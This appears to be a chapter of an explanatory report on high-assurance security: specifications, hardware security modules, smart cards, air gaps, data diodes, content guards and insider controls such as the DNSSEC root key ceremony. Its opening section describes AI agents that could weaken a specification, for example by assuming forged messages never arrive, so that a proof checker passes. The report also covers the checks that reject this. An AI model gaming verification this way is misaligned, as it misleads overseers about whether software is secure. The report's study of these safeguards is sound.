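### Does the specification say what people need?

When proofs are easy to produce, the specification becomes the hardest part to get right. The zlib project's main theorem, for example, is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing the result returns the original. This leaves a gap that is easy to miss, because a version that crashed when decompressing any file made by another program would still satisfy the theorem. An attacker is likely to send such a file.

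*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) reports a similar problem in security software that AI agents wrote and verified. In one case the proof was correct, but nobody had specified the property that mattered. The checker confirmed 49,280 separate statements about the code, and the project also ran 1,600 tests. The project attributed the software's reliability to several layers of checking rather than to proof alone.

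AI agents create a further risk, because weakening a specification can be easier than proving that a program meets it. An agent that can't prove a program always rejects forged messages could add the assumption that none arrive, and the checker would accept the proof. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* describes automatic checks that reject weakened specifications, invented axioms and tricks that make the checker pass a program without a proof. AlphaProof Code's agents likewise had to prove the specifications people had approved.

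These gates keep a specification from getting worse, but people still have to judge whether it was right to begin with. At Microsoft, experts design and review the formal versions of cryptographic standards, even when AI helps write them, and can compare each one with a published document. DeepMind's reviewers had a harder job, because "nobody else can read the messages" has no single agreed mathematical form. Even an expert needed a long time for seL4's main theorem, so few outsiders may work through 26,000 lines.

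DeepMind therefore also tested its specifications by putting two long-fixed bugs back into a copy of Signal's code. In both cases, AlphaProof Code proved that the altered version was insecure. It could not have done so if the specifications had been too weak to rule out those bugs. The test is weaker evidence that the specifications would rule out unknown kinds of bug, because the team chose two that people already understood.

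Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of the difficulty by choosing to prove the absence of memory errors. This property hardly needs interpretation, because nobody wants memory errors in any program, but it is only a small part of what users expect.

Because attackers don't have to start from the specification, they can find mistakes that reviewers miss. seL4's developers valued the HACMS attacks partly because a Red Team with the source code and control of the camera's computer might have exposed an assumption they had overlooked.

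## Devices that guard cryptographic keys

An ordinary computer keeps an encryption key in memory, where anyone who takes over the machine can copy it, even if the encryption program is correct. Banks faced this problem in the 1970s, when they began giving customers PINs for cash machines. IBM's system calculated each PIN from the customer's account number and one secret key, so a dishonest employee with the key could work out every PIN. Banks doubted that commercial operating systems would ever protect the key from bank staff.

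A *hardware security module* (HSM) is a small, separate computer that holds a key and uses it but never releases it. When a customer types a PIN, the bank's main computer passes the encrypted PIN to the HSM, which reports only whether it is correct. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) traces how the idea spread from military cipher machines and banks to web servers and prepayment electricity meters.

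An intruder who controls the main computer can still send requests to the HSM. But the owner can log those requests, limit their number and stop them by removing the intruder, whereas a stolen key keeps working until the owner has replaced it everywhere.

### Inside a hardware security module

IBM's 4758, a card that plugged into a server and cost about $4,000, is unusually well documented. Anderson describes its construction in the *Tamper Resistance* chapter of his textbook.

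The outer defence is a plastic sheet that wraps around the electronics and contains four overlapping zigzag conductors. A chemically similar resin covers the sheet. Cutting or drilling breaks a conductor and sets off the alarm. An earlier IBM design used fine wire in epoxy, but a patient attacker could wear away the epoxy with a sandblaster and connect a bypass around each wire. The conductors in the newer sheet are hard even to find.

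Sensors protect against attacks that don't break the mesh. The memory that holds the keys normally loses its contents when the power is cut, but below about −20 °C it keeps them for several seconds, which could give an attacker time to cut the module open and read the keys. Better modules therefore erase their keys if they get too cold. This makes them awkward to ship, because aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, and some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay no longer worked when they arrived. Inside the mesh, aluminium shielding and a filter on the power supply block signals that could reveal the keys.

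Erasure has to be fast, so the HSM should have little to erase. The 4758's banking software encrypts its working keys under one master key, so wiping the master key makes all the others unreadable. Wiping can fail if a key has stayed in the same memory cells for too long. In one module that had used the same master keys for years, about 90 percent of the relevant bits returned to their old values when the power came on.

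Older meshes need a battery to detect tampering, but *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) describes newer ones that don't. Tiny manufacturing differences give each mesh a unique electrical fingerprint, from which the device calculates its top-level key at start-up. Drilling through the mesh changes the fingerprint, so the device can no longer calculate the key.

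The last part is the command set, the list of requests that the HSM accepts. An HSM in a cash-machine network might check PINs but reject requests to generate them for new accounts. The mesh offers no protection if these commands allow too much.

### The four levels of FIPS 140

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main certification scheme for such devices under a standard called FIPS 140. Its physical requirements rise with each level:

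| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | Detection of attempts to open the device, and erasure of its keys |
| 4 | Detection of attacks from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

Level 3 covers a wide range. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) cites as an example the HSM behind Amazon's key management service. Public documents for that HSM mention a hard metal case and a switch that erases the keys. Anderson found that experts could often break level 3 devices easily, and many of the better commercial products were designed for an unofficial "level 3.5".

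The 4758 was the first device of its kind to reach level 4, and few others have done so since. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) counted four on sale, from IBM and Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about its defences, so buyers depend heavily on the testing laboratory.

The current version, FIPS 140-3, took effect in 2019. It refers to international standards for its requirements and makes few major technical changes. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date for moving the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to its historical list. US agencies can keep using modules on that list in existing systems, but new systems need a module from the active list. A lapsed certificate therefore restricts purchases but doesn't make the device weaker. Agencies can't skip validation, because NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* treats data protected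 by unvalidated encryption as unencrypted.

### Smart cards and military encryptors

A smart card does a similar job on a single chip of at most 25 square millimetres. It has no battery, so it can't detect tampering while it is unpowered. Many cards have a sensor line across the top of the chip, but the chip checks it only after the power comes on. Before then, an attacker can cut and reroute the line with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that rents for about $100 an hour.

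Card issuers can limit the damage from a successful attack by giving each card its own secret, so that breaking into one bank card exposes only one account. Pay-TV companies often put the same key in every card, so one successful attack let pirates sell any number of copies, and attackers targeted their cards especially heavily.

Smart cards have also earned some of the industry's highest certificates. Barthe describes a mathematical model of JavaCard, a software platform for smart cards, and this model supported a certification at EAL7. Such a model does not cover side channels, such as a card's power use. In 1998 the researcher Paul Kocher announced an efficient way to extract keys by measuring that power use, and every card then on the market proved highly vulnerable.

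The US military uses encryptors that the NSA has certified as "Type 1" for classified information. The NSA doesn't publish their designs or its evaluations of them, so outsiders can compare only the general approach. According to Anderson and colleagues, modern military cipher machines run secret algorithms in tamper-resistant chips. Users carry the initial keys in a separate chip, the *crypto ignition key*. The one for the STU-III secure telephone, in service from 1987 to 2009, looked and felt like a door key.

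Because the Walker family had sold US Navy keys to the Soviet Union for more than 20 years, the NSA wanted a stolen key to be useless without one of the encryption machines. Even with a machine, a thief shouldn't be able to use the key to decrypt anyone else's messages. Military equipment must work from −55 to +155 °C, so it can't treat cold as a sign of attack the way a bank's hardware security module (HSM) does. Some devices instead seal their memory in a steel can with enough thermite to destroy the memory.

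### Attacks on certified devices

Attackers have found several ways around good enclosures:

| Year | Target | What the attacker needed | Equipment or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | IBM 4758 with its banking software | 20 minutes' access and one employee's permission | A $995 circuit board |
| 2017 | RSA keys from Infineon chips (ROCA) | The public key | At most about $40,000 of computing for a 2048-bit key |
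| 2018 | Vasco Digipass 270, a login device | The device | Acid and good laboratory technique |
| 2019 | Gemalto HSM | A way to send it commands | The maker's own software emulator |
| 2024 | Login tokens with Infineon chips (EUCLEAK) | The token | About $11,000 of equipment |

The two Infineon cases affected many products at once because the German chipmaker reused the same cryptographic library. In ROCA, the library generated flawed keys, and researchers led by a team at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that anyone could calculate the private key from the public one. The attack required no physical access to the chip, so tamper resistance could not prevent it. Estonia suspended the certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards. In EUCLEAK, Thomas Roche of the French company NinjaLab recovered a key from a YubiKey, a popular login token, by measuring the chip's electromagnetic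 emissions. That flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations.

These failures don't make certificates worthless, because evaluators do test for the attacks they know about. But a buyer shouldn't count dozens of certificates for products that share one library as dozens of independent checks.

### Stealing a bank's key with legitimate commands

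*Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* (Clayton and Bond, 2003) describes the attack on the 4758, which did not tamper with the enclosure. Clayton and Bond tried it in a simulated bank, targeting the key used to calculate customers' PINs.

The device ran IBM's banking software, the Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA), which used the DES cipher. A DES key has only 56 bits, so banks protected important keys with triple DES, whose keys each consist of two DES keys, called halves. If the halves are identical, triple DES is no stronger than DES.

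The CCA gave each key a type. *Data keys* could encrypt any data, while *exporter keys* could encrypt only other keys, for transfer to another bank. The software blocked the export of a triple-DES key under an exporter key with identical halves.

Banks loaded shared keys in parts. Each security officer typed in one part, and the device combined them with XOR, an operation that flips chosen bits. No officer could learn the key alone, but any one of them could flip bits of it by changing their own part. The attack used this weakness as follows:

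1. The insider has the device create a data key that she doesn't know, then combines it with every number from 0 to 16,383. She now has 16,384 unknown keys, but she knows how they differ. She encrypts a block of zeros under each and saves the results.
2. She makes 16,384 related exporter keys in the same way, all with identical halves. She exports one data key from step 1 under each of them and saves the results.
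3. She adds a part with two different halves to an exporter key. The device now accepts it as a full triple-DES key and exports the bank's PIN key under it. She takes all the results home.
4. Her own equipment encrypts zeros under one DES key after another until a result matches one from step 1. A single match reveals all the data keys, because she knows how they differ.
5. She now knows the data key that she exported in step 2, so she encrypts it under trial keys until a result matches one from that step. This reveals all the exporter keys, including the one from step 3.
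6. She decrypts the PIN key.

The large sets of keys make the search practical. Clayton and Bond used a programmable circuit board that tested 33 million keys a second. Finding one particular DES key would have taken it about 35 years on average. With 2¹⁴ (16,384) keys to match, it needed an average of only

2⁵⁶ ÷ 2¹⁴ = 2⁴² trials,

or about 37 hours. Their actual searches took between 5 and 37 hours, and the attack needs two of them.

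Speed mattered because banks usually completed their first round of audits within three days. Bond had published the theory in 2001, in *Attacks on Cryptoprocessor Transaction Sets*, but a direct implementation required three visits to the device, a week to a month apart. The new version needed only one visit, short enough to fit in a lunch break.

IBM fixed the software in February 2002. The person who checks a finished key can now approve it without being able to change it, and the device no longer lets users turn a key with identical halves into one with different halves. Todd Arnold of IBM wrote that month that nobody had reported a real attack using the method.

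The 4758's level 4 certificate remained valid because it covered the enclosure, and the attack used only permitted commands. Anderson's group never found a way to attack the hardware, and the device had a formally verified operating system. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) explains the general problem that an unexpected sequence of valid commands can break the security policy.

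Other products had the same weakness. Clulow's *On the Security of PKCS #11* describes several such attacks on an interface that many manufacturers had adopted as a standard. Anderson thought most HSMs were worse than IBM's. Banks needed compatibility with old equipment, and Visa kept requiring new commands, each of which could be insecure in combination with the existing ones. Some firms now sell firewalls to protect HSMs from the computers that use them.

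Ordinary programming errors are also a risk. In the 2019 Gemalto attack, two researchers fuzzed the company's emulator and found a buffer overflow that let them install their own firmware on a real HSM and download all its secrets. A short command list reduces both risks because there are fewer combinations of commands to analyse and less code that could contain errors.

### Two layers of encryption

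Any single device may have an undiscovered flaw, so the NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme requires two independent layers of encryption when agencies protect classified data with commercial products instead of a Type 1 encryptor. For example, a laptop might connect to a classified network through one encrypted tunnel inside another, so that an attacker who breaks the outer tunnel still finds only encrypted data. The two tunnels use different keys and products from different manufacturers, or at least separately written code.

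If each of the two layers has a 1 percent chance of containing a flaw that the attacker can use, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both have one is 0.01 percent. But independence is hard to achieve. Products from competing brands may contain the same Infineon library, which would bring the risk back towards 1 percent. Both layers may also use the same approved algorithms, so a mathematical weakness could defeat both. Two tunnels also don't protect the laptop, where the data has to appear unencrypted.

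### When the algorithm itself fails

AI has made mathematical weaknesses a more pressing concern. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program. It was designed to resist future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review in a NIST competition. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage fees. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

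The expected work to recover a key for the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to provide the security their designers intended. Anyone can check the result by running the code to see whether it recovers a key, as *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) points out. PostQuantum.com reported that HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. Nobody had to replace HAWK because it had not been deployed.

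On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed weaknesses in some cryptography already in use, but said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that each had found such weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so better code can't remove them. The companies say the flaws do not affect NIST's new *post-quantum* standards, which use different mathematics to resist quantum computers.

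Neither company has named the affected algorithms or published its methods. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the unconfirmed outside speculation, much of it about elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption on the web. The companies' plans are better evidence of how seriously they take the problem. They had expected moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography to take several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

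Owners therefore need to be able to replace an algorithm without replacing the whole system. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA's advice includes listing the algorithms in use and deciding what to do about equipment that can't take updates. Key-guarding devices are a particular problem because their designers make them hard to change. A smart card with its algorithm built into the circuits has to be thrown away. An HSM can take new firmware, but the attack on Gemalto's HSM shows how dangerous a badly protected update route is. An HSM also needs a signature algorithm to recognise genuine updates. If that algorithm is the weak one, an attacker may be able to forge an update, so it should be among the first that owners replace.

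The post-quantum standards may also need replacing one day. In late November 2026, Anthropic published separate research that weakens the mathematical case for two of them. The research found no practical attack, and NIST remains confident in both standards, but Anthropic is somewhat less sure of their long-term security.

An attacker who records encrypted traffic today can read it once its encryption algorithm is broken, even if that algorithm is quickly replaced. The data that must stay secret longest should therefore move to new algorithms first.

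## Air gaps, one-way links and shielded rooms

Encryption protects data on a network that attackers can tap, but only as long as nobody can break the algorithm and the computers at both ends are secure. An owner who doubts either can keep the most important computers disconnected from all other networks.

### What counts as an air gap

An *air gap* is the absence of any network connection between a system and less trusted systems. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, defines it more exactly, requiring that the systems have no physical connection and that data moves between them only manually, under human control. In Shirey's example, two computers stand on opposite sides of a room and a person carries a disk across. Shirey's definition doesn't mention radio, so a computer with its Wi-Fi switched on might meet it. Josefowitz (2022), in *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, replied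 to a proposal to add "or wirelessly".

Some common arrangements are harder to classify.

A machine updated by USB stick passes Shirey's test, because a person carries the data. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, is stricter. It treats passing removable media between two systems as bridging the gap. The difference matters when a program copies itself to the stick without the owner's knowledge and starts itself on the second computer. A person has carried the stick but hasn't controlled the transfer, so attackers still have a way into a machine with no network connection.

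A classified network that spans continents often runs over shared cables, with an encryptor at each site. It fails Shirey's test, because a wire connects each encryptor to the outside world. The Australian Signals Directorate counts cryptographic separation as a form of air gap, so the network meets its definition. Shirey's usage seems more helpful, because the separation lasts only as long as the encryptors work, and a flaw in one could let in attackers who could never have reached an unconnected machine.

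A laptop carried between rooms keeps its air gap if it never connects to anything. If it joins an unclassified network in one room and a classified one in the next, it can carry malware into the classified network and secrets out of it, as a USB stick could, even though it is never connected to both at once.

NIST's *logical perimeter* quotes an American glossary for national security systems that even uses "air gap" for the point where a person reliably reviews a system's output. So a buyer who hears that a system is air-gapped still has to ask what crosses the gap and who checks it.

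### Separate networks in shielded rooms

Governments mostly build a separate network for each classification instead of relying on multilevel security. The US military uses NIPRNet for unclassified work, SIPRNet for Secret and JWICS for Top Secret. The Australian Signals Directorate reports that Australia has no authorised multilevel systems.

Someone who needs several networks may have a separate computer for each and turn from one to the next. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues call this a "swivel-chair setup" in *vCDS*. A more convenient arrangement sends keystrokes and mouse movements from a classified computer to a less classified network and returns only pictures of the screen. The user can work on both networks but can't move files between them. Using a less classified computer to view a classified network is dangerous, because an attacker who controls that computer could record the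 secrets on its screen and send commands to the classified network.

Inside a building, engineers separate red circuits from black ones, as in Rushby's encryption device. A red cable carries unencrypted secrets and emits a weak radio signal. A black cable, which carries ciphertext, can pick up that signal if it runs beside the red one and carry it out of the building. Installers therefore keep the two a set distance apart and filter the power supply. They also use optical fibre where they can, because it doesn't emit or pick up radio signals.

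The US government calls the study and control of such emissions TEMPEST. According to a declassified NSA history, a Bell Telephone researcher noticed during the Second World War that a cipher machine produced spikes on an oscilloscope across the laboratory, and found he could work out the original message from them. The army doubted that this mattered in practice. Bell's engineers then spent an hour recording signals in a building about 80 feet from an army cipher centre in New York, and recovered about 75 percent of the text.

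Owners can use equipment that emits less, put ordinary equipment in a metal enclosure, or keep eavesdroppers at a distance. NATO's standard grades equipment for eavesdroppers about 1, 20 or 100 metres away, so a base with large grounds can often buy cheaper computers than an embassy that shares a wall with its neighbours. An enclosure needs filters on every wire and conductive seals around the door, since a small opening can let signals out. Low emissions don't prevent every attack, and TechTarget's *What is air gapping?* mentions a demonstration in which researchers aimed radio waves at screens and keyboards and gathered information from the reflections.

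Intelligence Community Directive 705, issued in 2010, sets the rules for secure rooms in US intelligence. It covers *sensitive compartmented information*, which requires special approval on top of a clearance. People may store, use or discuss such information only in a SCIF, a room that an official has inspected and accredited. The technical specifications cover locks, alarms and who may do the building work. Walls must normally make ordinary speech unintelligible outside, and ducts larger than 96 square inches need bars or similar barriers to keep people from crawling through. A TEMPEST specialist decides how much shielding each site needs, so not every SCIF is fully enclosed in metal.

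Phones threaten such a room because they contain microphones and radios. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls* bans unclassified mobile devices from buildings with classified systems unless the responsible official allows them. Even then, people must not connect them to classified systems or use their wireless functions, and security staff can inspect them at random.

### How a data diode works

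Even the most secret network needs weather reports, maps and software updates from outside. A *data diode* can bring them in without letting anything out.

An ordinary optical link has two fibres, one for each direction, with a light source and a detector at each end. An optical diode has one fibre, with just a light source on the sending side and a detector on the receiving side. Malware on the receiving side can't send anything back through the diode, because that side has no light source. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) contrasts this with software that blocks the return channel on an ordinary link, which works only if the software is correct and the operators use it properly.

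Most internet traffic uses TCP, which can't work across the diode because there is no return path. In TCP, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived and the sender repeats the rest. Even opening a connection requires a reply. Each side of the diode therefore has a proxy, a computer that handles connections on behalf of others. The first proxy accepts the file and sends the acknowledgements itself, then passes the contents through the diode using a simpler protocol that needs no replies. The second proxy rebuilds the file and opens a new connection to its destination.

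If a packet goes missing in the diode, nobody can automatically request it again, so the sender has to include enough extra data for the receiver to repair the loss. Suppose the link loses 1 percent of packets at random and a file fills a million of them. Sending every packet three times reduces the chance of losing all copies of any one packet to

0.01³ = one in a million.

With a million packets, however, the file still has a 63 percent chance of arriving incomplete.

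An *erasure code* works much better. In the simplest version, the sender transmits packets A and B and their XOR, and the receiver can rebuild A or B from the other two packets if one is lost. A stronger code adds 10 repair packets to every 100, and any 100 of the 110 are enough to recover the data. A block then fails only if more than 10 of its packets are lost, a probability of about one in 58 million. The whole 10,000-block file fails about once in 5,800 attempts. This adds 10 percent to the traffic, compared with 200 percent for sending everything three times.

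In practice, data is often lost in bursts, for instance when the receiving computer falls behind, so designers also limit the transmission speed and spread each block over time. If a file still arrives damaged, the receiver can detect the damage with a checksum, but someone has to request another copy by a different route.

Owners choose the diode's direction according to what they want to prevent. A classified network usually needs one that only lets data in, so that secrets can't leave. A power station may use one that only lets data out, so that office staff can read its instruments but can't operate its turbines.

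Malicious data can still enter through a diode that points inwards. Srinivasan and Vasu, who have applied for a patent on a design of this kind, list the ways an attacker could use such a link, including a buffer overflow in the program that decodes incoming packets. Their receiver checks a digital signature before it processes anything else, so the owner has to trust whoever holds the signing key. Malware that gets in can still destroy or alter data, even though it can't send anything back through the diode.

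Many organisations need traffic in both directions, so they install two diodes facing opposite ways. Data can then make a round trip again, but the diodes still help because they force traffic in each direction through its own set of filters.

### How a guard filters content

A *cross-domain guard* is a computer that connects two networks and passes only data that meets a written policy. According to *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (Adam, 2024), a US defence department briefing, a guard opens a few routes that are normally closed, whereas a firewall closes routes that are normally open.

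Suppose an officer on a Secret network wants to send an illustrated report to a less classified one. A guard that follows NIST's rules for such transfers would handle it roughly like this:

1. It confirms who sent the report and where it is going.
2. It identifies the file type from the contents as well as the name, and rejects any type that isn't on its list. It also has to decrypt or block encrypted data, because it can't inspect it.
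3. It splits the report into text, pictures, attachments and hidden information such as the author's name.
4. It checks each part for forbidden words, excessive length and unexpected characters.
5. It converts each part into a simple internal format and builds a new file from the result. Anything that doesn't fit the format gets left behind.
6. A second filter, with different code, repeats the checks, so that a bug in one image library doesn't defeat both.
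7. If the rules can't settle the matter, a person reviews the report.

The filters form a single line, so the report can't skip one, and the guard withholds anything that fails.

Rebuilding the file is one of the most effective steps, but it can't remove every hidden message. A 12-megapixel photograph has 36 million colour values, and changing the last bit of each can hide 4.5 megabytes without any visible difference. A guard can scramble those bits, but a spy can hide data in other bits instead. The Australian Signals Directorate concludes that a guard for complex files can only reduce the rate of such leaks, and warns that human reviewers can't reliably spot hidden content without technical help.

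Simple messages leak less data, but they can still leak secrets. A form with ten fields, each with 16 permitted values, can carry 40 bits, so malware that controls every field could leak a 256-bit key in seven messages.

### From the Standard Mail Guard to Raise the Bar

The Standard Mail Guard, an email product based on the LOCK kernel, shows how difficult guards are to build and maintain. LOCK could restrict each program to the output of the one before it, which forced messages through the filters in order. Smith (2013), in *TCSEC*, puts the work on LOCK's trusted computing base at 211,000 hours, or more than a century for one person. The guard never completed its planned A1 evaluation. Its makers expected the NSA to pay for it, but the NSA wasn't set up to do so.

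The NSA adopted the guard anyway because it accepted the argument for its security. Smith heard that military command centres were still using it in about 2007. But the software was hard to move to newer hardware, and the NSA didn't want to pay for a more portable version.

The NSA's current requirements for guards are called Raise the Bar. According to NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office*, they are meant to apply to every guard that protects classified US government information or is sold for export. Adam says the NSA updates them every year and requires laboratory testing of new guards. Developing a guard takes at least two to five years and costs millions of dollars. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *X-ARBITOR* passed after months of testing. Owl Cyber Defense's *A Brief Note on Raise the Bar and One-Way Transfer* predicts that the requirements will affect cost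 and performance and drive some vendors out of the market. Owl sells this kind of equipment, so it knows the market but also has an interest in it.

The NSA keeps the detailed requirements on a government network, so outsiders have to rely on documents such as NIST's. Daughety and colleagues, some of whom work for the US Air Force, object that nobody can independently check the test results and that existing guards have no formal proofs. They propose a guard based on seL4. This would give stronger evidence that data can't bypass the filters, but not that the filters can detect secret data.

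Experts also disagree about whether a good guard should need security patches. Smith recalls that Roger Schell, a leading advocate of high assurance, said that a properly evaluated system should never need one. Adam's briefing requires regular patches throughout a guard's service. Regular patching seems more realistic, because a guard has to interpret complicated file formats, and people keep finding new ways to abuse them.

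### The 2008 infection of US military networks

In 2008 someone plugged an infected USB stick into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The malware, agent.btz, spread through both unclassified and classified networks. It copied itself to USB sticks plugged into infected computers, and a Windows feature that ran programs automatically could then start it on the next machine. William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, disclosed the incident in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency.

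The malware Agent.btz got into a classified network despite its separation from other networks, but the separation made the malware harder to use. Agent.btz needed instructions from its controllers about what to steal, and it had no direct connection to them from inside the classified network. NSA analysts discovered it when they noticed its attempts to make contact, according to a 2011 account in the *Washington Post*.

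The attackers still had a slow way to get information out. The security company Kaspersky found that agent.btz also saved details of infected computers on the USB sticks, which people might later plug into a connected machine. Nobody has publicly shown that secrets left this way.

The Pentagon banned removable drives in November 2008 and relaxed the ban in 2010. The clean-up took about 14 months. The ban was unpopular with officers in the field, who had been using the drives to share combat images and reports.

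### Stuxnet

The Stuxnet malware, which researchers discovered in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. The plant's control computers were not on the internet. The security company Symantec traced the infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran, and the attackers probably expected someone from such an organisation to carry the malware into the plant on a laptop or USB stick.

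Once there, Stuxnet looked for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers. It changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that the plant replaced about 1,000 centrifuges around that time.

The air gap did not stop the malware from getting in or damaging the centrifuges. Sabotage doesn't require sending data out, so even a perfect barrier to outgoing data would not have protected them.

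The air gap did stop the attackers from reliably steering Stuxnet once it was inside, so they had to learn the plant's equipment in detail beforehand and build every instruction into the program. They also used four previously unknown flaws in Windows and two stolen signing certificates. Because Stuxnet had to spread by itself to reach its target, it also infected about 100,000 other computers by Symantec's count, which helped researchers find it.

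### Are air gaps a myth?

Many organisations that claim to have an air gap don't have one. Sean McGurk, a US Homeland Security official, told Congress in 2011 that his team had assessed hundreds of private companies and never found an industrial control network fully separated from the business network. On average, the team found 11 direct connections between the two. These findings are a good reason to inspect any supposed air gap, but they provide little evidence about how well a real one works.

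States can cross even real air gaps, as they did with Stuxnet, but defenders of air gaps argue that doing so is slow, risky and expensive. On a connected network, an attacker can try a new method within minutes of a failure and attack thousands of targets at once. Across an air gap, each attempt may depend on a person carrying something inside. Results can take weeks to come back, if they come back at all, and a failure may expose an agent.

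Defenders of air gaps have the better case, as long as they don't claim that a gap is enough by itself. A real air gap should stop most remote attackers up to RAND's OC3 level. It does much less against an OC4 operation, which can recruit staff and enter buildings, and it does nothing to stop a cleared employee who decides to carry data out. Nobody can reliably measure the benefit, because the known cases leave out any attacks that went undiscovered. Malware that can make its own decisions may reduce the benefit, since attackers would have less need to direct it from outside.

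### The cost of staying disconnected

Patching is harder without a connection because someone has to download the update elsewhere, check its signature, scan it, carry it across and test it. Until the update is installed, the network still has flaws that attackers already know about. The update itself could also carry malware. A write-once disc is safer than a USB stick because malware can't add stolen data to a finished disc.

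Air gaps also make work slower and less convenient, so some users look for shortcuts. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that they may move data across a gap in uncontrolled ways. A guard can then be safer than an air gap because it checks and records every transfer, whereas an employee hurrying to move files on a USB stick may skip both steps.

But guards are expensive to run as well as to build. They need cleared specialists, a secure supply chain and constant maintenance, and the Directorate expects them to cost much more to run than other systems of similar size. It advises checking first whether an existing guard will do, or whether people can change how they work so that less data has to cross.

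## Controlling insiders, keys and the way software is built

An air gap does not protect against an employee who is allowed in the room, and a hardware security module (HSM) will use its keys for anyone with the right credentials. Nobody can prove that a person will behave correctly, so owners can only limit what each person can do alone and make it hard to act unseen.

### Vetting and limits on access

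*Vetting* means checking people's identity, finances, foreign contacts and past conduct before giving them access, and checking again later. It is poor at finding rare disloyalty. The National Research Council's 2003 study of lie detectors gave the example of a fairly accurate test used on 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. The test would catch eight of the spies but also fail nearly 1,600 loyal people, and the employer couldn't tell which were which.

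Other measures limit the damage from disloyal people who pass vetting. *Compartments* divide information by project, so a clearance alone isn't enough to see it. *Two-person control* requires a second authorised person for a critical action. *Split knowledge* gives each person only part of a secret, as when bank officers each enter one part of a key.

Logs help only if the people they record can't change them. An owner can send each entry over a one-way link to a machine that a different team runs. Each entry can also include a hash (a short fingerprint) of the entry before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash. An administrator with the only copy could still recalculate the whole chain, so someone else has to keep a recent hash.

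*Standing access* is permission that a person keeps even when they don't need it. The alternative is to grant access for one task and let it expire. An administrator who needs a system for two hours a month then has access for 24 hours a year, or about 0.3 percent of the time. A thief who steals the login has to wait for one of those sessions or get a new one approved.

### The arithmetic of disloyalty

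Suppose 200 people can each copy a secret alone, and each has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being disloyal. The chance that at least one is disloyal is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

If copying takes two people, the secret is at risk only when at least two are disloyal:

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ − (200 × 0.001 × 0.999¹⁹⁹) ≈ 1.7 percent.

If only 20 people have access, the first figure falls to about 2 percent and the second to about 0.02 percent. Two-person control is therefore much more effective in a small group.

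But one employee's disloyalty probably isn't independent of another's. The US Navy spy John Walker recruited his brother, his son and a friend. Colleagues also share grievances and political views, and the same flawed vetting may have let in several disloyal people. If a lone disloyal employee has five close colleagues, each with a 1-in-20 chance of agreeing to join in, the chance of at least two disloyal people rises from 1.7 to about 5.5 percent. However, two disloyal people who don't know about each other may never cooperate, since approaching the wrong colleague could mean prison.

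None of these figures covers an honest second person who approves a request without reading it. That may well be the commoner failure.

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

The most open example of these controls protects a key in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses. DNSSEC adds digital signatures to DNS so that computers can detect forged answers. Its chain of signatures starts at the root zone, the list of top-level domains such as .org. The company Verisign signs this list with a working key, which is itself signed with the root *key signing key* (KSK). Computers that check signatures, called validating resolvers, store the public half of the KSK in advance.

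The Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), which is part of the non-profit organisation ICANN, holds the private half in two guarded buildings, in California and Virginia. It uses the key about four times a year, in a ceremony that produces three months of signatures. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the work among these roles:

| Role | What they control | What they can't do |
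|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | One of the two keys to every deposit box | Enter the ceremony room or safe room without an internal witness |
| Internal witness | Checks that everyone follows the script | Enter the safe room without the administrator |
| Safe controller 1 | Combination of the safe that holds the HSMs | Serve as controller of the other safe |
| Safe controller 2 | Combination of the safe that holds the deposit boxes | Serve as controller of the HSM safe |
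| Crypto officers, seven per site | The other key to one deposit box each, which contains a smart card | Enter any part of the site without an escort |

The crypto officers are volunteers from the technical community who don't work for ICANN or Verisign. Three of the seven have to take part, an arrangement called a *quorum*. With a second witness and a system administrator, an ordinary signing takes at least nine people. It goes roughly like this:

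1. A manager who is somewhere else approves the visit, and the administrator and a witness enter together.
2. The two controllers open their safes. Three officers open their boxes, each with the administrator's help, and take out their cards in tamper-evident bags.
3. The team starts a laptop from a DVD, which malware can't alter, and the officers' cards activate an HSM.
4. The team loads Verisign's request and checks it, either against the previous one or by having a Verisign representative whom they know read out its hash.
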